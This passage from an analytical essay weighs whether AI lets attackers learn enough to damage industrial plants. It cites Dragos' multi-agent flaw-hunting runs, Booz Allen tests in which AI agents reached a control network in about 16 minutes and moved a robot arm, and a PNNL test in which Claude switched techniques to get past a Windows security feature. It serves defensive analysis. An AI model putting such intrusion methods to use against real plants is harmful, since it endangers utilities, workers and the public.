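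Bladow described the work in Dragos' *Refuted by Default*. The model reported hundreds of flaws, most of them false, and his team spent much of its effort removing the false ones. The team first had AI agents map what an outsider can reach, which parts of the system trust each other and what defences exist. Other agents then looked for flaws and reported everything plausible. A third set tried to refute each claim and rejected it if in doubt. These agents saw only the claim, not the reasoning behind it, because they tended to be swayed by a persuasive explanation. Claims that survived went to agents that had to demonstrate the flaw on a running copy of the software, and a final agent challenged the resulting write-up.

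In the largest run, about 6,900 agents spent three days on 63 code repositories and produced 2,094 candidate flaws. The sceptical agents refuted about 79 percent of them. Dragos then combined some of the remaining flaws into ten chains, each a series of flaws that together would take an attacker further than any one alone. Five worked from start to finish on a live system, four worked in part and one failed. The agents had rated eight of the ten as critical from reading the code, but only two kept that rating after the live tests.

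An earlier run used 748 agents and confirmed no flaws, because the test account did not have permission to reach the code under test. After the team corrected the account, the agents confirmed 12 flaws, four of them critical, with about a twentieth of the computing effort. This fits Lee's general view rather well, since the same model's usefulness depended on whether someone had understood the particular system and set up the test properly.

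AI also found working chains of flaws, within days, in the products of a company that specialises in security, which is less comforting. Bladow answers that defenders have a home-field advantage, because Dragos can give the model its source code, design documents and test systems, while an outsider has to work from the finished product and public manuals. That is a good argument for a software company, but it helps a water utility much less, because the utility did not write the code in its controllers and has to wait for the manufacturer to fix them. In his February slides, Lee reports that 26 percent of the security advisories Dragos reviewed had no patch when they were announced.

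Lee thinks most such flaws matter little in OT. His company judged that only 2 percent needed immediate action in 2025, since many would give an attacker no direct influence on operations. But if AI multiplies the number of flaws found, even 2 percent could be a lot of work for a small utility. The Glasswing tests involved monitoring software, so we can learn little from them about whether AI could plan an attack on a physical process.

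Lee claims that with EmberAI's help, IT analysts can work "as if they have a decade of OT", although he wrote in the same article that OT expertise takes years to acquire. He attributes this to the product's use of more than ten years of incident records and threat research, and in a June press release from Dragos he called that expertise hard to reproduce. Attackers don't have this archive, but the configuration files they have been stealing may be more useful to someone interested in one plant.

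For most plant owners, Lee recommends the same basic measures he recommended before AI became an issue. The SANS Institute calls them the five critical controls for industrial cybersecurity:

- **An incident response plan.** At the pump station, the staff would know whom to call and how to run the pumps by hand.
- **A defensible architecture.** An intruder in the billing system should not be able to reach the pumps from there.
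- **Network monitoring.** The town would keep a record of the commands that reach its PLCs and watch for unusual ones.
- **Secure remote access.** An engineer who logs in from home would need more than a password.
- **Risk-based vulnerability management.** The town would first fix the flaws that could affect the water supply.

The SANS Institute summed up Lee's July 2025 testimony with his phrase "Defense is doable", which he used again as a heading in his September 2026 essay. He emphasizes monitoring most. In the essay, he reported that companies with comprehensive visibility of their OT detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry. Monitoring probably explains some of that gap, but companies that can afford it are also likely to have more staff and better response plans.

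Dragos argued that Monterrey shows why prevention alone is becoming insufficient. That is an odd example, because the password kept the attacker out of the gateway. The company is more convincing when it points out that the attacker relied on familiar weaknesses. The attacker could reach the gateway's login page from an office network it had already entered, and only one password protected the gateway. A utility could fix both problems with better network separation and stronger logins, without buying any AI.

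## Whether AI can supply the missing knowledge

Lee's argument assumes that AI mainly writes code. The strongest objection is that a language model can also read, and can explain how a plant operates to someone who has never worked in one.

### Manuals, drawings and stolen files

Much of what an engineer knows about a plant is also in documents. At the pump station, a drawing shows which pump feeds which main, the manufacturer's manual gives the pump's limits, and the control program shows when the PLC starts and stops it. Textbooks cover the physics. A thief with these files would once have needed an engineer to make sense of them. If a model can take the engineer's place, the files give the thief site knowledge and perhaps process knowledge too. The configuration files that hackers stole from industrial sites in 2025 would then be more dangerous than they were at the time.

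Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, raised this objection in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. She was responding to Dragos' finding that several hacking groups were mapping control loops, which Dragos took as a sign that someone had told them to prepare to act. Thielemann worried that hacktivists or "anyone determined enough" could also learn about control loops, because technical drawings and process manuals "can be ingested at will from public sources". Paddy Harrington of Forrester, another research firm, said larger attack groups were already building their own language models from open-source ones. He thought they could use the record of past OT attacks to plan their own. Neither analyst named an attacker who had caused damage this way.

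Harry Thomas, founder of the OT security company Frenos, told Alspach that AI lets hackers acquire knowledge they might once have had to get directly from an engineer. Samuel Linares of Accenture said the new models can guide someone who knows nothing about OT "into doing very dangerous things". But Doc McConnell of Finite State, who used to work for the American cybersecurity agency CISA, thinks AI mostly lets attackers carry out run-of-the-mill attacks faster and in greater numbers. He says that much of what he has seen in OT required nothing novel. His view is close to Lee's forecast of July 2026. All three, like Lee, work for companies that profit from concern about security.

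Kim Zetter's testimony supports Thielemann less directly than it first appears to. At the July 2025 hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security, she said AI made possible malware that is more autonomous and adapts very rapidly to its environment. She also said AI would "really fast forward" the kind of work that went into Stuxnet. Neither remark was about teaching attackers how a plant works. Stuxnet's makers already had engineers, so AI could have improved their code without changing what Lee says they had to know.

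Another part of Zetter's testimony supports Thielemann better. She distinguished those with the ability to attack American infrastructure, mainly large states, from those with the will, such as terrorist groups, and warned that people with the will can buy the ability. She wasn't discussing AI at that point, but if Thielemann is right, access to a good model would be a cheap way to get it.

How much AI adds to the threat depends on which attackers are held back by a lack of knowledge. Waterfall Security Solutions, an industrial security vendor, counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. Harrington thinks organised criminals avoid hurting people because it is bad for business, and fear of retaliation probably restrains states. Expert advice from a model would not change either motive. It would most help angry people with few skills, who are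 also the least able to tell when the advice is wrong.

### A forecast from 2020

In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, Cary and Cebul (2020) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote that AI would instead "make the good attackers better" without improving the operations of less sophisticated ones. They were writing two years before ChatGPT and had in mind models that attackers would train on data from the target plant.

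Their main example was an experiment on a water treatment testbed. Researchers trained a model of the testbed using only data from its historian, the database where a plant stores sensor readings and commands. A second program then searched the model for ways to overflow a tank and found 27. In further tests, attacks found in the simulation also worked on the real testbed.

This is some of the best evidence against Lee's premise about process knowledge. The search found the settings that would make the tank overflow, so nobody had to work them out from engineering principles. The researchers could also rehearse on the model, whereas Stuxnet's makers had to build centrifuges to do so. But Cary and Cebul noted that the testbed had no offline mechanical protections. A relief valve at the pump station would open under pressure without any connection to the network, and it might not be apparent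 from the historian. Overflowing a tank is also a fairly simple goal.

In other experiments, machine learning produced false sensor readings that misled the controllers of a water treatment testbed and a gas pipeline testbed. The pipeline's controller raised the pressure beyond safe limits, and the intrusion alarms did not go off. The technique affected only the equipment under one controller, and a more sensitive alarm might have caught it.

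Cary and Cebul argued that amateurs would not benefit from AI, partly for practical reasons. An attacker would still have to write code for many proprietary protocols, get the data out of the plant and put malicious software in the right places. By 2026 writing the code had become much easier, as Lee had conceded. Their forecast about amateurs now depends mostly on their other reason, that attackers would still need industrial expertise, which Thielemann disputes.

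Experts keep one advantage, which is that an engineer may notice when a model misreads a drawing, whereas a beginner will find out only when the attack fails. Whoever wrote ZionSiphon seems to have made this kind of mistake by accepting file names that no desalination plant uses. However, ZionSiphon is an example of a model having to guess, and a model with the plant's real files would need to guess less.

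For this reason Cary and Cebul urged plants to protect their historians. Lee gave a related warning in his 2025 written answers to the House Committee on Homeland Security. He said that companies were already connecting AI to OT networks to harvest data, and that many had not fully considered the new route this gave attackers. His concern was access, but a product that collects years of plant data in one place also collects what an attacker's model would need to learn the process. The AI that plant owners adopt could therefore give attackers the knowledge Lee thinks they lack.

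### Tests in laboratories

In the summer of 2025, the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the laboratory's estimate that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. The purpose was defensive, since an operator who can replay an attack can check whether new defences stop it.

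The researchers had built some of Claude's tools in advance. When one failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude noticed and used another known technique. That took initiative, but it drew on knowledge of IT. Anthropic does not report that Claude worked out by itself how to harm the water process, and mentions neither a safety system nor operators trying to stop Claude. The time saved is still impressive for a model that Anthropic no longer counts among its best.

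Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, obtained a more worrying result in 2026. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reported that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated OT laboratory. Starting from a compromise at the edge of the network, the models reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They found their way through unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. 三村 (2026), in a Japanese report on the test, *AIエージェント、工場の制御システムへ約16分で到達*, wrote that the laboratory resembled a factory and the equipment included a robot arm.

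The 16 minutes do not include breaking in from outside. Even so, the Volt Typhoon group failed to get from the edge of an American utility's network to its controls in more than 300 days. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because a real utility may have much better internal barriers than a laboratory. But the models' result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mainly writes code. The models needed protocol knowledge to move the arm, and they must also have picked up some site knowledge along the way, because the systems were unfamiliar.

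It is uncertain how much site knowledge an attacker needs. A laboratory is usually smaller and tidier than a plant where engineers have spent 30 years adding equipment and making undocumented changes. 三村 also warns about SCADA connections that have already been authenticated. An intruder who knows little about the equipment can use such a connection to send the equipment commands it will accept, much as Russian attackers used the operators' own screens in Ukraine in 2015.

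Moving the arm was probably a planned physical consequence in a narrow sense, since the models had objectives and met them. But it required little process knowledge, because a robot arm moves when it receives the right command. To wreck a machine with the arm, an attacker would have to know what is within reach, how much force the arm can apply and what would stop it before it did damage. The result matters even if it involved no understanding of manufacturing, because an arm that moves unexpectedly in a real factory could injure someone or halt the line.

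Its importance also depends on whether a safety system was guarding the arm, whether operators were trying to intervene and whether a person approved the models' actions along the way. The headline results don't answer any of these questions. 三村 discusses human approval, but this could be either a condition of the test or a safeguard for factories to adopt.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. According to ExecutiveBiz, it sells Vellox Labs Guile, which lures attackers' AI away from important systems and towards decoys. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a separate Booz Allen study, found that a leading model could carry out "the full cyber kill chain" against a real network without help. That phrase refers to the steps of an ordinary network intrusion, not to Lee's ICS Cyber Kill Chain, so the study provides evidence about breaking into networks but little about attacking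 a physical process. Booz Allen also argued that testing models in isolation understates the risk. The Pacific Northwest experiment supports this, because Claude relied partly on tools that the experiment's researchers had made.

Judging from his argument, Lee would probably reply to the robot arm test that operating equipment is easier than predicting the effect on a plant. That is a fair reply about planned destruction. But the test still undermines his stronger claim that each new site takes attackers a long time to learn, unless real sites turn out to be much harder for AI than Booz Allen's laboratory.

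### AI and the controllers themselves

On 1 September 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covered a study that found Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking PLCs used by water utilities and other industries. The knowledge involved is mainly of protocols, along with a product's weaknesses.

Such knowledge is valuable because it transfers well. Someone who learns how to exploit a flaw in one PLC can try it wherever a utility has installed the same model and not fixed the flaw. But they can know how to take over the device without knowing what it controls at a particular site. Testing the device alone also can't show how operators or a safety system would respond.

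Dragos wrote in its May article on Monterrey that current models provided no novel OT-specific capabilities. The PLC study makes that claim harder to defend. Dragos might answer that exploiting flaws specialists already understand isn't novel, though this too is an inference, not a published reply. That answer would be weak, because an attacker who lacks a skill gains a great deal from a model that can supply it, even if many specialists already have it.

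In August, about three months after Dragos published its Monterrey findings, the NSA, CISA and other American agencies issued advisory AA26-231A. Kovacs (2026), in *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*, reported that the agencies were warning critical infrastructure organisations about attacks on Siemens controllers. Hackers were therefore already using AI against real industrial targets.

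Siemens devices are an obvious target for an attacker who wants to reuse what he learns from AI. Cary and Cebul reported that Siemens had the largest share of the markets for industrial software and factory automation, at 20 percent, and that experience with its devices could make parts of the next attack easier. But Stuxnet's makers also had to understand centrifuges, and help with Siemens controllers would not have given them that knowledge.

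The word "target" can mean anything from looking for a reachable device to shutting down a plant. It does not establish that the hackers intended or achieved a particular physical effect, or show what safety systems they faced, although real sites in these sectors commonly have operators who can notice a problem and take over by hand. The advisory fits Lee's January remark about hype rather badly, but it fits his July 2026 position quite well, because he had already said that more IT attackers would turn to OT.

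### What the documents leave out

Cary and Cebul list what an attacker would have to find out to burst a pipeline, including the pressure required, the pumps that serve it and any safety features that could prevent the rupture. A model with the manuals, the drawings and access to the network could plausibly find most of this information. The safety features are the hardest to establish, since some are mechanical and the drawings may be out of date. An operator might know that a valve sticks, or that a colleague replaced it with a different one, and may never have written it down.

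An attacker can sometimes learn such things by probing the plant, but this is risky. Cary and Cebul mention Havex, malware that gathered information about industrial networks. Defenders reportedly discovered one copy in 2014 because it had accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown. An AI agent that explores a plant quickly could make the same mistake much sooner. That would be a failure for a saboteur who needed months of secrecy, but it might suit a hacktivist who wanted the plant to stop.

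None of the tests or attacks described here shows AI supplying enough process knowledge to destroy equipment at a working plant. This is only limited reassurance, because plants do not reliably know when someone has attacked them. Lee told the House Committee on Homeland Security that defenders monitor about 10 percent of American infrastructure of this kind. He also said that numerous incidents he knew of, including explosions, were cyberattacks that the government was treating as maintenance problems. He did not identify any of them, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If he is right, the first destructive attack planned with AI could easily be recorded as a mechanical fault.
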